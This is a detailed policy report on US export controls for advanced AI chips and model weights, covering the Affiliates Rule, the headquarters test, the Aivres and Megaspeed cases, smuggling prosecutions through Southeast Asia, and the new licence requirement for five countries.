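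The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, it would give BIS authority to regulate foreign persons' access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR. This would reverse the premise of the 2009 opinion, because a rental could need a licence even if no chip changed hands. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the Act to cover foreign use of computers inside the United States, which section 744.24 leaves out. The Act would not itself set thresholds, so BIS would still have to write a rule to use its new authority.

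Cloud companies would then have to collect much more information. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) advises them to expect closer scrutiny of foreign users with possible links to China, and to prepare to verify customers and document individual transactions.

The bill has support from both parties. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names the Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as backers of the Senate version, S. 3519. To become law, the bill needs Senate approval and the president's signature. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and the House will have to pass it again.

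## Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese and blacklisted companies

A Chinese company can try to buy chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore instead of renting them abroad. Two US rules, the Entity List and the headquarters test, limit such purchases, but both had gaps in 2025 and 2026. BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries but suspended the extension six weeks later. For about a year, exporters could not be sure that the headquarters test was still in force.

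### Why a listing stopped at the named company

BIS began the Entity List in 1997 to keep goods out of foreign nuclear weapons programmes, and later widened it to cover other threats to national security and foreign policy. A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

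Until September 2025, a listing covered one legal person. If BIS listed a Shenzhen company, the listing also covered its Beijing branch, even if the branch used a different name, because a branch is legally part of the company. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so exporters could sell to it until BIS listed it too. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives BIS's reasons for abandoning the standard BIS called "legally distinct".

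Before then, BIS had to list subsidiaries individually. Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist* reported that in March 2025 BIS listed six subsidiaries of Inspur Group, a large Chinese server and cloud company, for helping to develop supercomputers for the Chinese military. Five were in China and one was in Taiwan. BIS had listed Inspur itself in 2023, but that listing did not cover the six subsidiaries. A company can register a new subsidiary much faster than a committee can list one, and BIS acknowledged that keeping up took substantial effort and still allowed companies to set up new, unlisted subsidiaries.

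### The 50% rule and its suspension

Under the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, exporters must treat a foreign company as listed if listed companies own at least half of it, directly or through other companies. BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs US financial sanctions and has long treated a company as sanctioned if sanctioned persons own at least half of it.

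The rule adds together the stakes of different listed companies. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so exporters need a licence to sell to C. If the two owners face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply. The rule also works down a chain of ownership, so if C owns half of Company D, it covers D as well, although the two listed companies' combined economic interest in D is only 25%. A direct stake of 49% does not trigger the rule by itself.

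BIS made exporters responsible for finding out who owns their customers. Liability is strict, so an exporter that ships to a covered company without a licence is liable even if it did not know about the ownership. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out, apply for a licence or find a licence exception that applies. A significant minority stake or shared directors count as a "red flag" that calls for further checks. Companies covered only because of their owners can ask the committee for an exemption.

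The rule was in force for six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, during a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025). Days before the year was up, BIS extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. China's commerce ministry likewise suspended its own controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will return automatically in January. Until then, the "legally distinct" standard applies again, and an unlisted subsidiary can receive goods that its listed parent cannot, unless another rule prevents it.

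### The year of doubt over the headquarters test

For advanced chips, the headquarters test, in force since November 17, 2023, should make up for much of this weakness, because it applies whether or not BIS has listed the buyer.

The doubt arose because BIS had moved the part of the test covering the top class of chips, which includes the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell generation, into the AI Diffusion Rule, but had left the requirement for the weaker class where it was. In May 2025 BIS told its officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*). An exporter reading the regulations could then conclude that a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary still needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the strongest.

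A year later, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened," dated May 29, 2026, spread through Washington. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the test still applied everywhere outside the United States.

BIS also pointed exporters to its procedure for disclosing their own violations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* took this as a possible sign of closer enforcement and advised companies to review recent sales. On June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covers servers and other equipment containing the chips.

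### The dispute over whether a gap existed

BIS says the requirement never lapsed. An Nvidia spokesperson called the supposed loophole a "social media story" and said the company's partners had always acted as though it didn't exist. China's commerce ministry protested against the guidance, but trade lawyers told the South China Morning Post that it mostly clarified existing rules, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). The best evidence for BIS's position is from before the dispute. In May 2025, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) told clients that the restrictions still in effect included those on sales to certain companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country.

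Chris McGuire, a technology expert and former State Department official, disagreed. He said the 2025 announcement let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips without a licence, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that some Trump administration officials feared the same about subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia.

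BIS is probably right about the law, since an agency does not repeal a rule's requirements by announcing that it will not enforce the rule. But a requirement does little to prevent sales if exporters believe nobody is enforcing it. If BIS pursued an exporter over a sale in, say, December 2025, the exporter could also argue that the agency had not given fair warning.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought in this period. One unnamed industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands had been exported (*US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, 2026). According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by The Edge Singapore, separate controls cover Nvidia's and AMD's sales to Chinese customers anywhere, so the memo's argument could help only the companies that assemble their chips into servers. That narrows the possible gap less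 than it might seem, because suppliers usually sell the hardware as complete servers.

In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power to demand information on what the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) calls the administration's failure to enforce the chip controls.

The table compares the rules for selling advanced chips to five hypothetical buyers. The first four are in Japan, which has no destination-based licence requirement.

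| Buyer | Entity List alone | With the Affiliates Rule | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary wholly owned by a listed Chinese company | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Subsidiary wholly owned by an unlisted Chinese company | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Company owned 35% and 15% by two listed Chinese companies and 50% by local investors | No licence | Licence | Unclear |
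| Company owned 33% by a listed Chinese company and 67% by local investors | No licence | No licence, but a red flag | Unclear, probably no licence |
| California company wholly owned by a listed Chinese company, buying inside the United States | No licence | No licence | No licence |

Two results in the last column are uncertain because BIS did not define "ultimate parent" in its guidance. A 100% owner clearly qualifies, but a company with several part-owners may have no single parent.

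### Inspur's American arm and the Indonesian servers

The last row of the table resembles Aivres, a California server maker that was called Inspur Systems until 2023, the year BIS blacklisted Inspur Group. In an August 2023 report, Inspur's Shenzhen-listed company still described Aivres as its wholly owned American distributor, according to Asia Times. The Shenzhen company's annual report the following April no longer mentioned the business.

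In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced one of Aivres's sales to a Chinese user. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation*, Aivres bought Nvidia chips and sold 32 racks of GB200 servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. The end customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that planned to train models for finance and scientific research. The Journal reported that Inspur owned a third of Aivres's parent company.

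Nvidia did not need a licence to sell the chips to Aivres, because a sale within the United States is not an export and the headquarters test covers only destinations abroad. BIS had not put Aivres on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule was in force for part of that autumn, including October, when the servers reportedly went into operation. But it covers only foreign companies, and Inspur's reported share of Aivres was below half in any case.

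Aivres's sale to Indosat was an export, so a licence requirement could have applied, but BIS had no enforceable one for Indonesia at the time. The Entity List did not apply because it restricts what listed companies may receive, and Inspur was on the selling side. The AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed a licence requirement. Thea Kendler, a senior export control official in the Biden administration, told the Journal that the rule would have let the government examine the buyer as well as the exporter.

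It is less clear whether the headquarters test applied to that export. Indosat is not a Chinese company, but the test covers chips "for" a company headquartered in China. Indosat reportedly bought the servers after Aivres helped it secure INF Tech as a client, so BIS could argue that the servers were for INF Tech from the start and that Aivres knew it. But lawyers told the Journal that the deal complied with US rules. Aivres also made the sale while exporters were unsure that the test was in force.

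Indosat gave INF Tech use of the servers as a service, and BIS did not then treat such services as exports. INF Tech said it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said Chinese and American customers go through the same checks. Aivres did not respond to the Journal's questions.

Accounts of the Journal's investigation disagree about where the servers are. PC Gamer wrote that they had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* said they were running in Jakarta and that INF Tech was renting them. The Tom's Hardware account fits the other facts better, since lawyers are unlikely to have approved an unlicensed shipment of Blackwell servers to China.

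Today the export to Indosat would need a licence for two reasons. Indonesia is now a controlled destination, and INF Tech's access to about 83 million TPP (2,304 × 36,000) is nearly seven times the threshold in the remote access rule. Nvidia's sale to Aivres would still not need a licence.

### The wider trade through Aivres

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that a blacklisted Chinese server maker's American subsidiary had freely exported Nvidia's most advanced chips. Asia Times and IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) both identify the subsidiary as Aivres, the company in the Indonesian case. According to the Times, Aivres sent at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. This included more than $3 billion of servers with Blackwell chips, about thirty times the value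 of the Indonesian sale. The Times relied partly on records from the trade-data company ImportGenius. It also found that Aivres kept the same offices and workforce after its name change and continued to serve Inspur's global business.

Summaries of the report differ on where the chips ended up. IANS wrote that the goods went from Southeast Asia to China. Asia Times wrote that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which could happen without the hardware entering China. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) names the recipients as Megaspeed and Aolani, which provide cloud services in Malaysia. This matches Reuters' earlier *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), which describes a plan for Aolani to install about 500 Aivres systems, with roughly 36,000 Blackwell chips, for ByteDance in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5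 billion. Using chips in Malaysia remotely was generally lawful at the time, but moving the servers to China would have required a licence. An Nvidia spokesman said the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that work with it to follow the export rules.

It is also unclear who owns Aivres. According to Asia Times, a Chinese financial columnist calls it a sister company of Inspur's listed business and no longer a subsidiary. Other Chinese commentators claim, without official evidence, that the state-owned China Greatwall Technology Group now controls it. Ownership would affect which rules cover any foreign company that Aivres set up. If Inspur owned all of Aivres, the Affiliates Rule, when in force, would cover the foreign company. If Inspur owned a third and no other blacklisted company held a stake, the rule would not cover it. If China Greatwall owned Aivres,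 the rule would not apply either, because BIS has not blacklisted China Greatwall, but the headquarters test would apply because the parent is in China.

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (November 2026) identified at least two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. Kommersant names them as Aivres and RiCloud AI, which belongs to Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings of Shenzhen. RiCloud AI's partner status with Nvidia gives it priority access to chips. US authorities have not accused RiCloud AI or Yuxing of any violation.

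### A 50% threshold or a test of control

BIS considered a threshold lower than 50% and invited comments on it. Its main argument for 50% was that many exporters already apply that figure for Treasury sanctions, and data companies sell ownership checks based on it. An exporter can also apply a percentage without judging anyone's motives. But a listed company can keep a subsidiary outside the rule by selling just over half of it to friendly investors while continuing to run it.

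A test of control would cover who runs a company as well as who owns it. Evidence might include who appoints the directors, provides the money and places the orders. The Times's findings about Aivres's staff, offices and work for Inspur are evidence of this kind, but such evidence is hard to collect. The newspaper's reporters reviewed thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, visited sites in three regions and interviewed more than a dozen people. An exporter cannot do that for each customer, and strict liability for a wrong answer would penalise exporters that had checked carefully.

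Even the 50% rule creates more work than BIS's figures suggest. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save exporters 245 licence applications. At its estimate of about 30 minutes per application, that is only about 120 hours of form-filling in total. Checking the ownership of customers that turn out to need no licence is a larger burden. *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls these investigative duties "eye-popping". The headquarters test requires similar work from chip exporters. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises them to trace each customer's ultimate owners, wherever the customer operates.

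The Affiliates Rule partly combines the two approaches. Exporters apply the 50% ownership threshold and follow up red flags, while the government can investigate a company below the threshold and list it by name. This division of work seems sensible because officials can obtain intelligence and company records that exporters cannot. But it depends on the government acting, and BIS did not list Aivres when it listed six other Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025.

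Lowering the threshold to 25% would cover foreign companies in which a listed company holds a third, as Inspur reportedly does in Aivres's parent, but also many in which the listed shareholder is a passive investor. The red flag for unknown ownership may be more useful against companies that conceal their shareholders. Tom's Hardware notes that Aivres does not disclose its owners. A company that did the same could lose sales under the rule if the exporter knew that a listed company held some share.

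None of these tests would prevent Aivres from buying chips in California. The Affiliates Rule covers only foreign companies. The export control statute authorises a list of "foreign persons", so BIS might struggle to add an American company to the Entity List. BIS can issue a denial order, which removes a company's export privileges, but only if there is an actual or expected violation.

BIS can still control what Aivres sends abroad. Aivres now needs a licence to ship advanced servers to most buyers in Indonesia and the four other countries that BIS added in November 2026. It doesn't need one to supply an independent data centre in Japan, unless it knows that Chinese customers there will exceed the remote access threshold.

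## Resale and smuggling through third countries

In diversion, a company buys servers in a country to which they can be exported without a US licence, and someone then sends them on to a place where US law forbids them, such as China. This brings the hardware into China, which may never happen when a Chinese company rents chips abroad or buys them through a foreign subsidiary.

The EAR cover re-export from a third country as well as the original shipment, so the gap lies in enforcement. American officials cannot search a warehouse in Singapore or Malaysia on their own authority, and until mid-2025 neither country had its own rule matching the US chip controls.

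### How a lawful sale becomes diversion

An AI server usually changes hands several times before it is used. Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which sells finished servers to a distributor or data-centre company, which may pass them to an affiliate or customer. Each seller knows the next buyer and relies on that buyer's written statement of who will use the servers and where.

That statement can be false from the start if the named user is a shell company, or a real company with no need for the machines. It can also become false later, if a customer in China offers more for the machines than the buyer can earn by keeping them. In both cases the server maker's records show a delivery to a permitted address, because the shipment that needed a licence happens after that delivery.

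Responsibility therefore depends on what each party knew. A seller with no reason for suspicion breaks no rule if its customer's customer ships servers to Shenzhen, but the EAR defines knowledge broadly enough to cover sellers who ignore warning signs. Prosecutors have a clearer case against whoever re-exported the servers, but that person often lives outside the United States.

Invoices do not reliably show where chips go. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for 18% of its revenue but shipped less than 2% there. Multinational companies often centralise their purchasing in Singapore, so the difference is not evidence of smuggling. However, investigators have to trace shipments to find the chips.

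### The American prosecutions

By mid-November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), which summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. The alleged smuggling involved semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

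Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million of the funding came from China. The Justice Department announced the pleas in December 2025, on the same day that President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. That does not excuse earlier exports of the chip to China without a licence.

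In a smaller case, prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with conspiring to export chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allege that a Tampa company posing as a property business bought the hardware, and that 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips reached China. Agents disrupted two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Prosecutors traced about $3.9 million in payments from China and also brought charges of smuggling and money laundering. At 4,992 TPP each, the 400 A100s total about 2 million TPP, a sixth of what a Chinese company may now rent in a foreign data centre without triggering the remote access rule.

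In the largest case, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun in March 2026 with conspiring to divert complete servers assembled in the United States to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Liaw co-founded the Californian server maker Supermicro, which was not charged. Prosecutors allege that the three sold through a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The charges are conspiracy to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to violate the export control statute, the last of which carries up to 20 years in prison.

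They also allege that the group placed thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse to satisfy inspectors. If a court finds that this happened, it will be a serious warning that an auditor can visit the right address, count the right number of servers and still be wrong about whether the chips are there.

On December 8, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one, charging three defendants with conspiring to divert U.S. technology (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The same day, Farrell reported that the department had linked Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, to a multibillion-dollar scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips (*DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). The link remains an allegation.

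### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore has prosecuted people over the same kind of trade for a different offence, charging three men with fraud by false representation on February 27, 2025. Prosecutors allege that the men lied to the server suppliers, for instance about who the end users would be. Soon after the charges, they said the transactions came to about $390 million. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that preliminary investigations found that servers from Dell and Supermicro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then on to Malaysia.

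On July 1, 2026, prosecutors charged four companies in the case, and by then the authorities had seized assets worth S$56 million. *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026) reported further charges against four individuals at the same time. In November a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges, according to *Nvidia chips fraud* (AsiaOne, 2026). Most are for consenting to fraud in the purchase of servers, and *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) adds that one is for acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct. Of the other four people, three face charges of fraud and money laundering, and one faces charges of fraud and fraudulent trading.

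Shi's charges correspond to 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Police allege that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, used these transactions to obtain 917 servers from a third, Aperia International, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). The new charges brought the total to five people and six companies. If each server held eight H100s, a common arrangement, they would contain 7,336 chips with about 116 million TPP, nearly ten times the remote access threshold. The servers may have held other chips, so this estimate only indicates the scale.

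The fraud charge concerns a lie told to the supplier, so Singapore can secure a conviction without showing that the servers reached China or enforcing American law. The case depends on the statements that suppliers require from buyers. Suppliers ask for these partly because of the US export rules. If a supplier asked buyers no questions, prosecutors would have much less basis for a fraud charge.

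### Megaspeed

Megaspeed has long been under suspicion without being charged. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), and later became a cloud company and a large buyer of Nvidia chips. Evertiq puts its reported purchases at more than $4.8 billion over two years. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) gives a higher figure of $12 billion, but for deals that a Megaspeed executive reportedly helped to broker, some of which may have involved chips that went to China. Neither figure measures diversion, since a data-centre company has lawful reasons to buy chips on this scale.

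The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation. The two departments usually don't comment on open cases, but they made an exception in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement From Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) to correct what they called inaccurate information. They did not say which reports they meant.

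At the same time, Singapore's police and customs service were investigating a group of companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The investigation began in February 2025. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from the Ministry of Home Affairs, describes servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations.

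The American and Singaporean governments learned late of each other's interest in Megaspeed. On June 24, 2025, BIS officers visited the company for a post-shipment verification, which checks that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. The visit was voluntary, since BIS has no power to compel one in Singapore. The ministry writes that this was the first it knew of American interest in the company. By then the Commerce Department had been investigating for at least six months and Singapore for four.

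Singapore needed sales records from Supermicro to compare with the declarations, but found the company's cooperation limited. It raised the problem with American officials on July 7, 2025, and has repeated its request several times since September 2025, but the ministry says it has received little help. Singaporean police therefore lacked evidence from the United States, whose controls were at stake. The dates suggest that the Justice Department may have had reason to hold material back while it prepared its own case, since it charged Supermicro's co-founder in March 2026.

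In February 2026, Singapore authorities concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They issued a stern warning for inaccurate information given during the inquiry and barred the executive from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since February 2025.

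BIS applied its own lower standard in November 2026 when it added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state that any diversion had taken place. Sending any item subject to the EAR to one of the seven now requires a licence, and applications face a presumption of denial. BIS named three Megaspeed companies in the region separately, as it must while the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

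Megaspeed says it takes its export obligations "extremely seriously" and has cooperated with US authorities. It has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the company welcomed appropriate scrutiny. A complete inventory that outsiders could check would do more to settle the question than any of the published sales figures.

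### What Singapore and Malaysia prohibited

Singapore requires permits for strategic goods, mostly those on lists agreed by groups of governments. The US set its chip thresholds alone, so they are not on these lists. Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", in the ministry's words, but it expects companies to take those controls into account and prosecutes fraud committed to get around them.

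On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or send in transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. It used a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item that they know or suspect will be used for a restricted purpose. At the time, the ministry was still considering whether to add the chips to its regular list of controlled items.

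The table follows a batch of H200 servers bought by an independent Singaporean company with no American or Chinese parent.

| Journey | Early 2025 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Singapore | No US licence | US licence |
| Singapore to Malaysia | No US licence; no Singaporean control matching the US chip rules | US licence; Singapore's position unchanged |
| Malaysia to China | US licence; no Malaysian permit specific to AI chips | US licence; Malaysian permit, required since July 2025 |

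In early 2025, only the last leg of the route was restricted, and only by a country the goods would not pass through. Malaysia had no chip rule of its own that a customs officer could have applied on finding the servers at the port.

Malaysia's permit covers only goods that leave the country, so a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre does not need one. The permit also does not create a register of chips that arrive. In December 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that officials were struggling to enforce the new US rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers in their own country.

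### The licence for five countries

BIS now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and gives the risk of diversion as its only reason. The exporter must identify the buyer to the government before the machines leave, when BIS can still refuse the licence, attach conditions or ask for more evidence. A dishonest buyer can lie to BIS too, but the lie comes earlier, and an applicant who knew of it can be prosecuted in the United States.

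Public cases make it easy to see why BIS chose four of the five countries. The servers in the Singapore fraud case and the Megaspeed inquiry went through Singapore to Malaysia, and prosecutors in Florida described a route through Malaysia and Thailand. A White House official also said that Moonshot AI's alleged remote use of chips took place in Thailand. The servers that Aivres sold and INF Tech rented were in Indonesia, and lawyers considered that sale lawful. The Indonesian case suggests that BIS was concerned about Chinese use of chips abroad as well as physical diversion.

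Brazil fits less well, since none of these cases ran through it. TikTok announced a very large data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará in 2025, which may have drawn attention to the country. But the headquarters test already covers chips for TikTok's Chinese parent, so the project alone would not explain a licence requirement for everyone else.

Companies with US headquarters or a US parent must file monthly reports in return for their exemption, according to Stan. The exemption spares the big American cloud companies, which run data centres in the region and which US authorities can subpoena at home. It also gives them an advantage over local competitors. A company with a parent in Texas could take delivery of chips for a data centre in Johor and report it later, while a locally owned company building next door would have to wait for a licence for the same chips.

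A company headquartered in the United States is easier to investigate, but it can still be dishonest. Hao Global was a Texas company, and the largest indictment names the co-founder of a California company. A monthly report would also reach BIS after the delivery, when the chips might already have moved. It is mainly useful as a record that investigators can compare with what they later find in the data centre. The exempt companies remain subject to the remote access rule, so they cannot buy chips without a licence and then rent the capacity to large Chinese customers.

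BIS has threatened governments as well as companies. Besides restricting imports, requiring more licences for chips and adding names to the Entity List, it may downgrade the US export control status of countries that tolerate evasion. Licence requirements and exceptions depend on country groups, so a downgrade could affect trade in many goods other than chips. BIS may also temporarily ban exports to foreign companies or people involved in evasion.

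The duties of a government threatened with import restrictions are hard to define. Singapore prosecutes false statements to suppliers but refuses on principle to enforce another country's unilateral controls. Malaysia requires export permits but does not know who holds the chips. An American official could say that either country tolerates smuggling, or could treat both as partners with imperfect laws. Treating them as partners seems more likely to produce evidence, because investigators need local police, customs records and access to buildings, and a government under threat has less reason to volunteer bad news.

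### The replies from the region

On the day BIS announced the rule, a Singapore government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone the use of links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Officials were also discussing the details of the measure with Washington.

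Malaysia has more at stake in data centres, which have brought it nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021. Johari told operators to comply two days after the announcement, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government wanted Washington to clarify the requirements and would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word. The government was also investigating alleged re-exports.

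Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim then accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The part he accepted requires the least of Malaysia, because American companies are exempt from the licence. Malaysia can refuse to impose limits on other investors itself, but it cannot exempt exporters from the US licence requirement, so Malaysian, Japanese and European operators in Johor still face it.

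Companies have mostly asked for certainty. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for clearer guidance and more support for Malaysian businesses dealing with the licences. Smaller operators have the strongest reason to want both, since they lack the legal departments of their American cloud competitors, and suppliers had reportedly begun to hold back servers meant for the region. Eco-Business' opinion article *The US-China AI chip war* describes the dilemmas Southeast Asian governments face over whether to align their technology with the United States or China and how to prevent illegal diversion.

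### Whether the trade will move to a sixth country

Some smuggling will probably move to countries where chips can be shipped without a destination licence. A reseller that relied on a Malaysian address can set up a company in Japan, for example, and the seller will again have to judge the buyer by its paperwork. The remote access rule adds to the incentive to smuggle, because Chinese developers who can no longer rent large clusters will pay more for smuggled ones.

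Moving a smuggling route to another country is harder than registering a company there. Malaysia was useful partly because it had so many real data centres that an order for thousands of GPUs looked ordinary. The same order from a country with little spare electricity and no cloud industry would look suspicious, and a cautious server maker would refuse it. Countries with large data-centre industries offer better cover, but several of them have close ties with American investigators. Smugglers would most likely respond by sending smaller shipments over more routes, which would raise their costs without ending the trade. Some shipments go directly from the United States to China under false descriptions, so they don't depend on a third country.

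The rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Adding one could therefore take days, but learning which one to add takes much longer. The Commerce Department noticed Megaspeed in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to it in mid-2025, and BIS listed it in November 2026. A sixth country could receive many servers in two years unless BIS learns sooner where chips are. Proposals for location checks on the hardware itself are meant to make that possible.

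Shared records would shorten that delay. Malaysia has asked for the names of chip importers, and BIS will now get many of them from licence applications. US law generally keeps these applications confidential, but allows disclosure when the Commerce Secretary finds it in the national interest. BIS could use that exception to give Malaysian customs officers the names and quantities for each approved shipment, and in return ask them to report when any of the machines leave the country.

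## Model weights and access to hosted models

A trained model can reach another country without any shipment of hardware for customs officers to stop. Its owner can copy the weights to a computer abroad, or keep them at home and let foreigners use the model over the internet. A foreign developer can also distill a hosted model by sending it large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. US export law does little to restrict any of this, so much of the control comes from AI companies' own rules.

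### The control on unpublished weights

BIS has tried once to control weights directly, through entry 4E091 of the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered unpublished weights from training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), companies with headquarters in the United States or in one of 18 allied and partner countries could send such weights without a licence to any place outside Macau and the D:5 countries, if the storage site met BIS's standards for data, computer and personnel security. Applications for anyone else faced a presumption of denial. An American company could therefore have run its best model in its own data centre in India, but BIS would almost certainly have refused to license a copy for an Indian company.

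The entry also covered foreign weights trained on chips under US export controls. The rule's text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extends this to foreign weights that someone has trained further or compressed. It also warns cloud providers that they could be aiding a violation if they help a customer from outside the allied group train such a model and the customer then exports the weights without a licence. A Chinese company that trained a model of this size in Malaysia would have needed BIS's permission to transfer the weights to China.

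Published weights were exempt because the EAR generally do not cover software or information that anyone can obtain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exception with the constitutional protection of free speech. Controlling published weights would also be impractical, since a licence cannot hold back a file that is already on public websites. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) added a second exemption for unpublished models less powerful than the best published one, even if their training had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Restricting these models would have achieved little, because a foreign buyer could have downloaded the stronger open one instead.

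These exemptions had little practical effect in January 2025, when King & Spalding knew of no open model above the threshold. But they made the scope of the control depend on what other developers chose to publish. Each stronger open model, including a Chinese one, would have exempted every closed model it surpassed. A developer could also have published its weights without a licence, even though it would have needed one to share them with a single company in Brazil.

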